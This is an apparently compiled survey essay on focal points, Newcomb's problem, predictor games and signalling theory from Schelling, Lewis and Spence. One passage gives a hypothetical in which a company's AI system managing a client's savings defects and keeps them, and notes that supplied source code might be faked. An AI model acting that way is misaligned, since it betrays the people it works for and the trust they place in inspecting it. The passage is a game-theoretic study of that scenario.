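# Schelling points and the missing formal theory of signalling in games with predictors

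## Coordination games, predictors and signals

A Schelling point, or focal point, is an option that people converge on without communicating, because each of them expects it to stand out to the others. The economist Thomas Schelling described focal points in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), and economists and philosophers have been trying ever since to explain precisely why people converge on them.

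In a predictor game, at least one player acts on a forecast of another player's action or policy. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the player might face. A player's disposition, meaning what she would in fact do in some situation, can therefore influence the forecaster even if she sends no message. Predictor games often have several acceptable solutions, and writers on decision theory now also appeal to focal points to say which one the players will reach, but there is still no formal theory to support that appeal.

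### Games with more than one equilibrium

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player from every combination of actions. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives the usual definitions for two players. A strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions; it is pure if it puts all the probability on one action and mixed otherwise. A strategy is a best response to the other player's strategy if no alternative has a higher expected payoff against it. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other.

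One of their examples concerns two people, Alice and Bob, who want to meet in Paris but have not agreed on a café. With only two cafés, and a payoff of 1 for meeting and 0 for missing each other, the game looks like this (Alice's payoff comes first):

| | Bob goes north | Bob goes south |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice goes north** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice goes south** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If either Alice or Bob goes north, the other's best response is to go north too, so "both north" is an equilibrium. "Both south" is an equilibrium for the same reason. In a third equilibrium, each tosses a fair coin and they meet half the time, which is worse for both. A coordination game is a game like this one, with several equilibria in which the players do better by matching their choices to one of them. Equilibrium selection is the problem of saying which equilibrium the players will or should reach. The payoffs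 here don't distinguish north from south, because swapping the two words leaves the table unchanged. The words are labels, features of the options that don't affect the payoffs. A focal point depends on salience, the property of standing out to a player, and salience often comes from labels.

However rational they are, players may not be able to reason their way to a meeting. Alice should go north if she thinks Bob probably will. Bob's choice depends in the same way on what he expects of her, so she has to consider what he expects her to do, and then what he expects her to expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) follows this chain through several levels and finds none that settles where they should go. Common knowledge that both will go to a particular café would settle it. A fact is mutual knowledge if everybody knows it, and common knowledge if everybody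 also knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end. The entry's example is a class in which each student privately knows that the instructor will be late. This is mutual knowledge, but each student might think she is the only one who knows until somebody says it aloud.

An announcement would therefore solve Alice and Bob's problem, but they cannot make one. They may well have common knowledge of the payoff table and of each other's rationality, but that does not determine which café to choose. Schelling proposed, in effect, that salience can partly replace the missing announcement.

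### Newcomb's problem

The best-known predictor game comes from the physicist William Newcomb, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000. An opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and she may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already examined her and has put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that she would leave the thousand behind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out her payoffs:

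| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Takes both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

According to causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation, which here means taking both boxes. Her choice cannot change what is in the opaque box, so whatever probability she gives to its being full, taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more to her than taking only the opaque one.

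The opposing argument, for one-boxing, starts from average winnings. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) suppose a predictor who has been right 99% of the time. With such a predictor, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. One-boxers would still do better with a much less accurate predictor. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) shows that they do better on average whenever the chance that the predictor expects two-boxing is higher for two-boxers than for one-boxers by more than the ratio of the small prize to the large one. With the usual prizes that ratio is 0.001, so a predictor who is equally accurate about both groups only needs to be right more than 50.05% of the time.

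Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the agent should take one box, and their functional decision theory (FDT) is meant to explain why. Under FDT, an agent should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere it is computed, including inside a predictor. They compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator causes the other's answer, but it makes no sense to suppose that the two give different answers to the same sum. When an FDT agent imagines taking both boxes, she also imagines that the predictor foresaw it and that the opaque box is probably empty.

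Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009, and Yudkowsky and Soares list it among the forerunners of their own theory. Under UDT, an agent should follow the policy that looked best before she observed anything. Before the predictor examines her, the expected payoff of one-boxing is about $979,000 higher than that of two-boxing, so an agent who follows UDT also takes one box. UDT is distinctive in cases where the agent sees something before she acts. Suppose both boxes are transparent and the predictor puts in the million only if it predicts that she would leave the thousand behind on seeing the million. An agent who follows UDT sees the million and still leaves the thousand, because if her policy were to take both, the predictor would probably not have put the million in.

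In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus on who is right, and proposes to settle the question by asking how the predictor works. If it relies on statistical patterns in people's histories and examination results, which Neal argues is feasible today, the rational choice is to take both boxes. If it simulates the participant's thoughts in full, she cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation. The simulation's choice causes the box to be full or empty, so CDT itself then recommends taking one box. The argument for one box assumes that a simulated mind is conscious in the way a real one is.

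Much of this dispute can be set aside when studying signals, because the two camps disagree far less about the disposition than about the act. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a causal decision theorist can accept that a rational person would prepare for the problem by cultivating a disposition to one-box, since that disposition prompts the favourable prediction, and still maintain that one-boxing itself is irrational when the time comes. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a CDT agent would eagerly accept a binding commitment to one-box if offered it before the predictor makes its prediction. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* goes further and suggests that FDT was never a rival to CDT and would be better named "commitment theory".

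### A predictor with a known rule

Newcomb's problem involves no coordination if the question is which disposition to have when the predictor looks. Nicolas Macé makes this point in a comment on the forum LessWrong, using a model named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. One player, the leader, moves first, and the other, the follower, sees the move and responds to it as well as possible. Macé suggests that the agent is a leader and a perfect predictor is a follower. The predictor fills the boxes before the agent chooses, but its action depends on hers as if it had come afterwards.

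Such games can be solved by backward induction, which the textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes in two steps. The first is to work out how the follower responds to each thing the leader might do. The second is to pick the leader's action that leads to the best result for her, given those responses. In Newcomb's problem, a policy of two-boxing leads to an empty box and $1,000, and a policy of one-boxing leads to a full box and $1,000,000, so the leader one-boxes.

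Errors in the prediction do not disturb this. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), the agent one-boxes with some probability p and the predictor has an accuracy α between 0.5 (guessing) and 1 (perfect). The predictor expects one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). With the usual sums the agent's expected winnings are then

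$1,000,000 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + $1,000 × (1 − p).

Raising p increases the first term in proportion to 1,000,000 × (2α − 1) and reduces the second in proportion to 1,000. So the best policy is to always one-box if α is above 0.5005 and never one-box if it is below, the same threshold as before. The paper's experiments used other payoffs, which put the threshold at 0.55, and the learning agent found the best policy on both sides of it.

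An awkward rule can also spoil the calculation by leaving the agent with no best policy. *How to formalize predictors* gives the case of a predictor that fills the box unless the probability of two-boxing is exactly 1. The agent wants to two-box with a probability as close to 1 as possible without reaching it, and there is no such closest number. The difficulty still lies in the arithmetic rather than in guessing what another player expects.

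Whether a predictor counts as a player is disputed. Stuart Armstrong, in *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, argues that one can always rewrite a predictor that forecasts behaviour in hypothetical situations as someone maximising a payoff. Macé concedes to a critic that some predictors' behaviour may not fit any payoffs. Kovařík and colleagues note that the literature on Newcomb's problem generally treats the predictor's behaviour as fixed, and therefore not strategic. The dispute hardly matters here, because the agent only needs to know the rule the predictor follows.

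Prediction of this kind can even remove a coordination problem. Suppose Alice prefers the north café and Bob the south, so that meeting in the north pays 2 to Alice and 1 to Bob, and meeting in the south pays 1 to Alice and 2 to Bob. Without prediction, both meetings are equilibria. If Alice knows that Bob will always predict her choice and go to the same café, she goes north and he follows. Kovařík and colleagues show that in a whole family of such games, the equilibrium that favours the predicting player disappears when that player is certain to use a perfect prediction. The effect on Bob depends on what would have happened without prediction. He loses if they would have met in the south, gains if both would have chosen at random and often missed each other, and is unaffected if they would have met in the north anyway.

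### When the rule is open

The last few paragraphs assume that the rule is fixed and that the agent knows it. Uncertainty about the rule does not change much if she can assign probabilities to the possibilities, because she is still one person maximising an expected payoff. Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, models an agent who is unsure whether the predictor can adjust the opaque box after seeing her choice. If she gives that possibility a probability of at least 0.001, one-boxing maximises her expected payoff.

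When the predictor chooses its rule based on what it expects from agents, the game can have more than one equilibrium. Weber's predictor is a player that cares only about being right. It can fill the box only for one-boxers, in which case the agent does best to one-box. Or it can leave the box empty whatever the agent does, in which case the agent does best to take both boxes, as predicted. Both pairs of strategies are Nash equilibria. Weber rejects the second because it relies on a threat that isn't credible. A predictor that saw the agent one-box would rather fill the box than be wrong. That is a good reason in this game, but it depends on the predictor being able to see the choice.

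A sturdier case comes from Kovařík and colleagues. Alice has $100,000 in savings and is thinking of letting an AI system from a company called Bobble manage them. If the system cooperates, each side gains $25,000; if it defects, Bobble keeps the savings and the profit, $150,000 in all. Alice may pay $7,000 to simulate the system first and learn what it will do. Two kinds of equilibrium exist:

- Bobble defects with high probability, and Alice walks away without paying for a simulation that would almost certainly bring bad news.
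- Bobble defects 7% of the time, while Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts blindly otherwise. Her average gain is $16,250 and Bobble's is $25,000.

The predictor is perfect in both cases. The cases differ in whether Alice expects Bobble to have a disposition worth paying to read, and in whether Bobble expects her to read it.

Letting both players predict each other has a similar effect. In the earlier café example, Alice prefers the north café and Bob the south. If each can now predict the other's policy perfectly, each chooses between insisting on their preferred café and going wherever the other goes.

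| | Bob insists on south | Bob follows his prediction |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice insists on north** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Alice follows her prediction** | 1, 2 | either 2, 1 or 1, 2 |

Alice insisting and Bob following is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse. If both follow, each forecast is correct wherever they end up, so their policies don't determine a café. Alice and Bob therefore have the same coordination problem as before, but with policies instead of places. Macé quotes another commenter who describes decision theory as solving an equation with several solutions and then picking "the (hopefully unique) best one". A single agent can do that, but Alice and Bob disagree about which solution is best.

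### Messages and dispositions

Signalling means giving another player evidence about one's type (one's private characteristics), information or disposition to influence that player's actions. The evidence can reach the other player by two routes, each with different difficulties.

A player chooses her message separately from her later action, so Alice can say "north" and go south. The receiver therefore has to ask whether somebody with other intentions would have sent the same message. In Weber's model, when the predictor can observe how likely the agent thinks it is that the box will be adjusted, it acts on that belief. If the belief is private and has to be reported, Weber needs a scheme of rewards and penalties, including a threat to inflict a loss, so that the agent gains nothing by lying.

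A predictor that reads an agent's disposition uses the disposition itself, or something closely tied to it, as evidence. The agent can make a perfect predictor expect one-boxing only by being someone who will one-box. This removes the problem of lying, but it also takes away most of her control over what she conveys, because the predictor decides which features to look at and how to interpret them. Armstrong imagines an agent who faces a shrewd but limited human predictor and wants to convey "I'll one-box if you're sharp enough to read that I will", and that she will otherwise take both boxes. He thinks this is hard to get across without words, though not impossible between people who know each other well.

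In practice the two routes overlap. A company that hands over its system's source code is sending a message about the system's disposition. Kovařík and colleagues warn that the code might be fake, or that the company might change it afterwards.

Two players may fail to coordinate even if one is disposed to signal honestly and the other pays attention. Suppose Alice's work takes her north on some days and south on others, and Bob, who wants to meet her, can see only whether she leaves home early or late. If he takes an early start to mean north, she does well to leave early on her northern days and late on her southern ones. If he takes it to mean south, she does well to switch the two. Each habit is the best reply to the matching interpretation, and each interpretation is correct given the habit. A theory of signalling would need to determine which disposition an agent should have, and how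 the other player will interpret it, when several such pairings are stable.

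## Schelling's focal points and the first theories of signalling, 1960 to 1973

In the 1950s, game theory was strongest on zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Schelling (1960, reissued 1980) argued that wars, strikes and price wars are seldom zero-sum, because the opponents also share an interest in avoiding mutual ruin. He called such conflicts mixed-motive games. To see how opponents could form compatible expectations, he first studied games of pure coordination, in which the players win or lose together. In one of his examples, a man has lost his wife in a department store. She is trying to guess where he will go, so it doesn't help him to work out where she would most like to wait. They need a place so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too.

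### The informal tests

Schelling gave a set of such puzzles to what he called an unscientific sample of respondents, and first published the results in *Bargaining, communication, and limited war* (1957). The respondents could not communicate, and each knew that the others were also trying to match answers.

| Task | Answers |
|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | 36 heads, 6 tails |
| Circle one of 7, 100, 13, 26, 99, 555 | 37 of 41 circled one of the first three; 7 came slightly ahead of 100 |
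| Tick one square in a four-by-four grid | 24 of 41 ticked the upper left; all but 3 of the rest chose the same diagonal |
| Write any positive number | two-fifths wrote 1 |
| Name a sum of money | 12 of 41 named $1,000,000 |
| Divide $100 into two piles, A and B | 36 of 41 made the piles equal |
| Choose a place to meet a stranger in New York | a majority went to Grand Central Station |
| Choose the time of that meeting | nearly all chose noon |

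Two of these respondents picked at random would have agreed on heads or tails about 75% of the time, compared with 50% if they had tossed coins. Forty-two coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as 36 to 6 only about three times in a million, so luck is not a plausible explanation even with so few people.

The number task is harder, because there are infinitely many answers. Schelling reports that people who are simply picking a number favour 3, 7, 13, 100 and 1, while people who are trying to match each other mostly settle on 1. He thought this was because there are several favourite numbers but only one smallest number. An option therefore has to be unique as well as prominent. He found the same with maps. On a map with a single house and many crossroads, eleven people went to the house and all met. Another four each went to a different crossroads.

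Schelling was teaching at Yale, in New Haven, when he ran the tests. He told Region Focus (2005), the magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, that many of the respondents were students and that a large share of them chose the clock at the station's information desk. He had already warned in the book that the answer might reflect where the sample lived. In the interview he also recalled a journey across the country with two friends, when all three thought of going to the main post office to find each other because they had arranged to collect letters from home at post offices along the way. Strangers without that arrangement would have had no particular reason to go there.

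The counts are good evidence that people can use labels to coordinate, but they don't show how often people in general would succeed or which features made an answer stand out. Schelling gives no figures for people who answered without trying to match, so it is also hard to tell how much of the agreement came from strategic thinking and how much from shared habits. Later experimenters added that comparison and used real money.

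### Why the payoffs do not settle the matter

Most of these tasks have the same kind of payoff table as Alice and Bob's first café game, with a 1 in each cell where the players match and a 0 everywhere else. Leading game theorists of the time, including Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, held that relabelling the strategies or the players should not change a game's solution. Schelling objected that labels are what allow the players to do better than chance. Rational players who followed a theorist's advice to ignore labels would do worse than they could on their own. So Schelling observed that people use labels and also claimed that they should.

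Schelling illustrated the difference between coordination and zero-sum games with Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, who are on separate trains and must each decide whether to get off at the next station. If Moriarty is hunting Holmes, Holmes can toss a coin so that Moriarty cannot predict his choice. But tossing a coin gives them only a fifty-fifty chance of meeting if they both want to, so they should instead look for a difference between the stations that both would notice.

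Payoffs can also distinguish the options, in which case they work as labels do. Schelling imagines four options whose names have been scrambled, so that the players can only tell them apart by what a match pays. Three pay each player $10 and the fourth pays $9. If both players aim for a $10 match, they succeed a third of the time and average $3.33. They do better to choose the $9 option, which they can both pick out because it is unique, and get $9 each. In a simpler game, matching on one option pays $9 and matching on the other pays $10. The extra dollar adds little to the winnings, but it lets the players tell the options apart, which underlining one of them would do just as well. Without any such difference, they would have to guess, and their expected winnings would fall to about half.

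The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten made the main attempt to do without labels. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) recounts that they looked for a natural rule that would pick one equilibrium in every game from the payoffs alone, and that Harsanyi held that rational behaviour should depend on nothing else. Schelling replied that any such rule would enforce itself once everybody accepted it, and so would its rivals. Two mathematicians might well converge on an elegant solution because each knows the other is a mathematician, and a husband and wife might head for the lost-and-found counter because they share a joke about the name. Schelling thought both cases involved the same mental process.

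Myerson argues that rational players may fail to reach an equilibrium that is better for everyone. In his example, two people each choose to be friendly or aggressive. If both are friendly they get 50 each, and if both are aggressive they get 20 each. If only one is friendly, the friendly person gets 0 and the aggressor gets 40. On an island where everyone expects aggression, somebody who tries being friendly drops from 20 to 0. Every islander may understand that the other equilibrium is better, but no one can get there alone. Everyone's expectations have to change together, and Myerson thinks bringing this about is a large part of what political leaders do.

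Schelling concluded that some of game theory has to be empirical. An analyst who knows one rational person's aims can deduce what that person will choose, but she cannot deduce what two people will both notice, any more than she can prove that a joke is funny. Later economists tried to make more of this deducible with formal models of salience.

### Bargaining without talking

Focal points would matter less if they worked only between people who want the same thing, so Schelling repeated the coin question with unequal prizes. If both players said heads, A got $3 and B got $2; if both said tails, the prizes were reversed. Sixteen of 22 A's and 15 of 22 B's chose heads. A random A and B would match about 58% of the time, well below the 75% of the first version. A would average $1.66 and B $1.25, while each would average $1.25 if both tossed coins. Schelling rightly says that the players together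 did much better than chance, but all of the gain went to the A's.

Players coordinated better when the convention was stronger. Three players, called A, B and C, each had to write the three letters in some order. If all the lists agreed, the players shared $6, with $3 for the letter in first place, $2 for the second and $1 for the third. Alphabetical order gives C only $1, the smallest share, yet 14 of 16 C's wrote it, as did 9 of 12 A's and 10 of 12 B's. At these rates, a random trio would agree on alphabetical order about 55% of the time, while three players writing random lists would agree on any order only about 3% of the time. C would prefer to come first, but has no reason to expect the other two to choose any particular order that puts C first.

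When two people had to claim shares of $100 and would get nothing if their claims came to more than that, 36 of 40 respondents claimed $50. Fairness could explain this as well as salience does. Schelling's other questions help to separate the two because he kept the structure and changed the story. In one, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to cover a $25 tax. Seven of 10 respondents with the lower income and 5 of 6 with the higher chose to pay in proportion, $10 and $15. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most people chose equal shares. In another, a man who had lost $16 had to agree on a reward with the finder. A mediator suggested $5, and all 15 respondents accepted it. The groups were tiny, and people's ideas of fairness may also change with the story, but the answers clearly depended on more than the sums at stake.

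Schelling thought the same thing happens when people can talk. Suppose a buyer and a seller would each rather give way than lose the sale, and each knows this about the other. Then at any price they consider, at least one of them could be pushed further. They stop only where neither expects the other to retreat again, which requires a point that differs in kind from its neighbours, such as a round number, an equal split, a precedent or a river. A negotiator who comes down from 60% to 50% can plausibly stop there, but if he comes down to 49%, his opponent will expect him to keep conceding. Schelling explained limits in war the same way. The armies of the Second World War could settle on "no gas" without negotiating, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom.

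The evidence for this extension is weaker. Schelling admits that the silent games alone would leave him guessing about open negotiations, so he also relies on the many real negotiations that settled on simple or familiar terms. Those settlements have other possible explanations, including convenience and the balance of power.

Myerson applies the idea to property. Two people stand near an asset worth 99 to either of them. If one claims it and the other defers, the claimant gets 99 and the other gets 0. If both claim it, they fight and each loses 1. In one equilibrium the first person claims and the second defers, and in another they do the reverse. In a third, neither has a recognised right, and each claims with probability 0.99 and gets 0 on average. A shared idea of who owns the asset therefore gives the owner 99 and leaves the other person no worse off than in the third equilibrium, even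 if neither cares about justice for its own sake.

### Commitment

A player who dislikes the focal outcome, or who faces a negotiation without one, can try to bind herself. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became a chapter of the book, describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him a total of more than $21,000, so he means it when he refuses to go higher. A seller who would accept $16,000 rather than lose the sale has to give in, unless she can find the third party and pay for the buyer's release.

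In general, a player commits herself by reducing some of her own payoffs in a way that the other player can see and she cannot undo. Schelling works through a game between players called Row and Column, in which Column moves first (Row's payoff comes first in each cell):

| | Column plays I | Column plays II |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays i** | 2, 5 | 1, 0 |
| **Row plays ii** | 0, 1 | 5, 2 |

Row's best reply to I is i, and her best reply to II is ii. Column can foresee this and plays I, which gives Column 5 instead of 2 and leaves Row with 2. Now suppose that before the game Row arranges to lose 5 if she ever plays i. Her payoffs in the top row fall to −3 and −4, so she will play ii whatever Column does. Column then gets 1 from I and 2 from II, and plays II. Row ends up with 5 and never incurs the penalty. A threat is similar, except that the player binds herself to a response she would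 rather not carry out, hoping she will never have to.

Commitments often rest on focal points. A union can hardly persuade anyone that it will strike for an hourly wage of exactly $2.0714, since $2.0244 would be nearly as good. But it can commit to a principle, such as profit sharing, that happens to yield the first figure.

A commitment is useless if the other player doesn't learn of it in time. Schelling imagines a society in which the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely, so whoever first says them with a price wins the bargain. If the parties bargain by letter, both may sign such commitments before either letter arrives, and then there is no sale. A party known to be unable to receive messages has the advantage, because nobody can deter him by committing first and the other side has to hold back. Schelling's respondents behaved this way when asked to imagine that they had parachuted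 into the same area and had to meet, with A knowing where B was but B having no idea where A was. Most of the B's stayed put, and nearly all the A's walked the whole way. Schelling thinks a radio that can send but not receive is better still, because its owner can announce where he is waiting and can't hear a counter-offer.

The disability helps only if the other player knows about it. A threatener who wrongly believes that his message got through may have to carry out the threat, which harms both sides. Bob, the perfect predictor in the café game, has the opposite handicap to the man with the broken receiver, because Bob cannot avoid learning where Alice will go.

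### Lewis's signalling systems

The philosopher David Lewis used coordination games to answer an old puzzle about language. Words seem to have their meanings by convention, but the first speakers would have needed a language to agree on the conventions. In his foreword to Lewis's *Convention* (1969), W. V. Quine describes the book as an attempt to explain convention without supposing that anybody ever convened. Quine says a certain indifference is the mark of the conventional, since "big" could just as well have meant small. Lewis defines a convention as a regularity in behaviour that people's preferences and expectations sustain, and that has a possible alternative. *David Lewis On Convention* tries to refute this definition, but according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026), Lewis's account is still arguably the received view in philosophy.

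Lewis's best-known signalling example comes from the American Revolution. The sexton of a Boston church can see whether British troops are setting out by land or by sea. Paul Revere can't see the troops, but he can see whether the sexton hangs one lantern or two, and he must then warn the countryside of an attack by land or by sea. Both men want the warning to be correct. Each has four possible policies, and if the two routes are equally likely, the chances of a correct warning are as follows:

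| | One means land, two means sea | One means sea, two means land | Always warn of land | Always warn of sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One for land, two for sea** | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| **Two for land, one for sea** | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| **Always one** | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| **Always two** | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The rows are the sexton's policies and the columns are Revere's. Two of the 16 combinations always produce the right warning, and Lewis calls them signalling systems. Each is an equilibrium, since a man who changed his policy alone would cut the chance of success to a half or zero. The two systems are equally good. With three routes and three signals there would be six such systems. The table also contains some poor equilibria. If the sexton always hangs one lantern and Revere always warns of land, the lantern conveys no information, but neither man can improve the result by changing his policy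 alone.

The historical pair had agreed on their code beforehand. For people who cannot do that, Lewis relies on salience, which he took from Schelling, and on precedent, which he regarded as one source of salience. If one lantern meant land last time, both men will probably expect it to mean land again, and each further success strengthens the expectation. Precedent explains well how a code persists but explains less about how one begins, because the first time some other feature has to make one of the codes stand out. Even an established precedent has to be extended to new cases. A history of "one for land" doesn't settle what one lantern means in a port where the enemy comes either by river or by sea, unless both men see the same likeness between the old case and the new.

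The meaning of a signal can therefore depend on a focal point. Alice's early and late starts, and Bob's two ways of reading them, form the same game as the lanterns. They still face an equilibrium selection problem when they use signals, because they first have to select a code.

### Spence's costly signals

The sexton has no reason to deceive Revere. In many other situations the sender would gain by lying, and the receiver knows it. Schelling had remarked that talk can require no sacrifice, but a move that does require one can reveal what a player really values. Michael Spence, one of his doctoral students, turned this idea into a model of hiring. In Spence (1973), *Job Market Signaling*, employers cannot observe how productive an applicant is but can observe her education. They can learn about her productivity from her choice of education even if she learns nothing useful, provided that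 education requires less effort or money from more productive people.

Suppose that half the workers will produce $100,000 for an employer and half will produce $200,000. A year of education costs the first group $50,000 and the second group $25,000, and makes nobody more productive. Employers believe that anyone with at least three years of education is highly productive and that everyone else is not, and they pay accordingly. The workers then face these net earnings:

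| | No education | Three years |
|---|---|---|
| **Less productive worker** | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| **More productive worker** | $100,000 | $125,000 |

Only the more productive workers study, so the employers' belief turns out to be correct. The signal is credible because imitating it would cost the less productive workers $150,000 and raise their pay by only $100,000.

There is nothing special about three years. A later chapter, *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, writes the cost of *e* years of education as *c*₁*e* for one group and *c*₂*e* for the other, with *c*₂ smaller than *c*₁. If the higher wage exceeds the lower by *w*, a threshold *e*\* separates the groups when

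*w*/*c*₁ ≤ *e*\* ≤ *w*/*c*₂.

In the example, any threshold from two years to four works. Everybody would study if the threshold were below this range, and nobody would if it were above. If the costs were equal for both groups, the range would shrink to a single point at which both were indifferent. *Signaling and Screening* (2009), a set of LSE lecture notes on the paper, states as the main result that infinitely many equilibria reveal the workers' productivity perfectly.

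In another equilibrium, employers take education to be uninformative and pay everyone the average, $150,000. Nobody then studies, so employers never see anything to change their minds. Both groups are better off here than with a three-year threshold, which leaves them with $100,000 and $125,000. A cost difference makes honest signalling possible, but it doesn't determine which standard employers will apply, or whether they will apply one. Spence saw that history could decide this. If employers judge men and women separately, the two sexes may face different thresholds even though their abilities and costs are the same, and what employers then observe will confirm each threshold.

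Lewis and Spence both assume that the fact a sender might convey is fixed before she chooses a signal. The troops have taken one route or the other, and the worker is already productive or not. The receiver infers from the signal which of these possibilities is true. Schelling's house buyer is a partial exception, since his bet changes what he is willing to pay, but he still has to show the bet to the seller. An agent in Newcomb's problem sends no separate message whose cost could deter her from lying, and if she can still shape her disposition, she has no fixed type for a signal to reveal.

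## Attempts to derive focal points from rational choice, 1975 to 2025

Schelling defended the use of labels on practical grounds, since players who use them do better than players who don't. Some later theorists wanted a stronger result and asked whether players who reason correctly from their own aims, and know this about each other, would arrive at the salient option by reasoning alone.

### Whether salience is a reason

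Gauthier (1975), in *Coordination*, imagines two friends who have agreed to meet off the 12:05 train from Leicester to London. When it is too late to write, they realise that two trains arrive at that time, a Midland train at St Pancras and a Great Central train at Marylebone. Neither cares which station they meet at. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier’s Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, gives each a payoff of 5 for meeting and 0 for missing each other. Both friends know that the Midland line carries more passengers, so the Midland train may well stand out to them.

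Gauthier denied that rational players could act on this directly, because it makes no difference to the payoffs. He also refused to add a rule that people should choose whatever is salient, since such a rule wouldn't rest on the value of the outcomes. He proposed that the friends change how they describe the choice. Each considers only two options, to seek the salient train or to ignore salience and pick a train at random:

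| | Friend seeks salience | Friend ignores salience |
|---|---|---|
| **Traveller seeks salience** | 5, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **Traveller ignores salience** | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

If both seek salience, they are sure to meet. Every other combination gives them an even chance of meeting, for an expected payoff of 2.5. Gauthier's "principle of coordination" tells players to do their part in the equilibrium that is best for everybody, so both should seek salience. A player who accepts the new table hardly needs the principle, because seeking salience is never worse than ignoring it and is sometimes better. The difficulty is justifying the new table. If the friends had described their options as "seek the quieter station" and "ignore how busy the stations are", they would have written down the same numbers and met at Marylebone.

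Gilbert (1989), in *Rationality and Salience*, argues that perfect reasoners have no reason to choose an option just because it stands out. In her example, a kidnapper is holding two strangers, Sally and Joe, in separate cells. Each must press one of four coloured buttons, and they go free only if they press the same colour. Both first hear a radio report about the president's birthday party, where the tablecloths, waiters' jackets and food will all be red. Red now stands out to both, and this is common knowledge. Sally reasons that she should press red if Joe will, but when she puts herself in his place to predict his choice, she finds only that he should press red if she will. This reasoning gives neither of them an unconditional reason to press red. Assigning probabilities doesn't help, because nothing in the story makes Joe more likely to press red than yellow.

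Gauthier's proposal has the same problem, since Sally has a reason to redescribe the choice only if Joe will redescribe it too. The philosopher Jane Heal had argued that choosing the salient option is rational because it is the only or most reliable way to coordinate. Gilbert replies that two people who both pressed yellow would coordinate equally well. She also considers a version of the story in which the radio reports that Sally and Joe both have a horror of red and will avoid it no matter what. Red still stands out, but only because neither will press it.

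Gilbert's argument is convincing if players know nothing about how people usually behave, as she assumes. But if Sally thinks Joe is even slightly more likely to press red than any other colour, she should press red, and Schelling's results would give her grounds to think he is. Gilbert accepts this. She suggests that people may feel an unreasoned pull towards whatever stands out, and that they then have a reason to follow it because they know others feel it too. Salience and a belief about Joe's tendencies can together give Sally a reason to press red, but she cannot derive that belief from his rationality.

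### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Gauthier's principle relies on payoff dominance. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player gets at least as much in it and at least one gets more. Harsanyi and Selten's theory of equilibrium selection combined payoff dominance with risk dominance, which concerns how safe an option is when a player doesn't know what the other will do. In a symmetric game with two options, the risk-dominant option is the one with the higher average payoff against a player who is equally likely to choose either.

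The two criteria can select different equilibria. In Myerson's island game, mutual friendliness is payoff-dominant because it gives each person 50, while mutual aggression gives only 20. But against a stranger who is equally likely to be friendly or aggressive, friendliness yields an average of 25 and aggression 30, so aggression is risk-dominant. *General Social Agents* (2025) notes that theorists have not agreed on any single criterion for all games. Such a criterion can be badly needed, since one game in the paper's collection has 10,051 symmetric equilibria.

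Even when the criteria agree, they don't explain why a player should follow them. Sugden describes two footballers on the same team who must choose left or right at the same moment, one to pass and the other to run. They have a 10% chance of scoring if both go left, an 11% chance if both go right, and no chance otherwise. Right is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. The philosopher David Hodgson drew attention to games of this form, now called Hi-Lo games, in 1967. Sugden imagines a coach telling both players to go right. The passer objects that right is good only if his teammate also goes right, and that the coach has given the teammate no better reason to do so than he has given the passer. This is Sally's problem again, although the payoffs now differ and the players want exactly the same thing.

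Neither criterion can choose between options that differ only in label. The two trains have the same payoff and carry the same risk. Harsanyi and Selten meant their solution to behave this way. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that the solution does not change under an isomorphism, which is a renaming of the players and options that leaves the structure of the game intact. For the trains, Sugden concludes that a theory that uses only the payoff table and makes a single recommendation must tell each friend to take each train with probability 1/2, so they will meet half the time.

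### Symmetry and history

The economists Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller (1990) studied what players can achieve by playing the same game repeatedly when they have no shared language for their options. Such players must treat two options alike unless the payoffs or earlier play distinguish them. Charness and Sontuoso (2019), in *The Doors of Perception*, explain that earlier play implicitly labels the actions, so that a player can choose to "do what you did last time".

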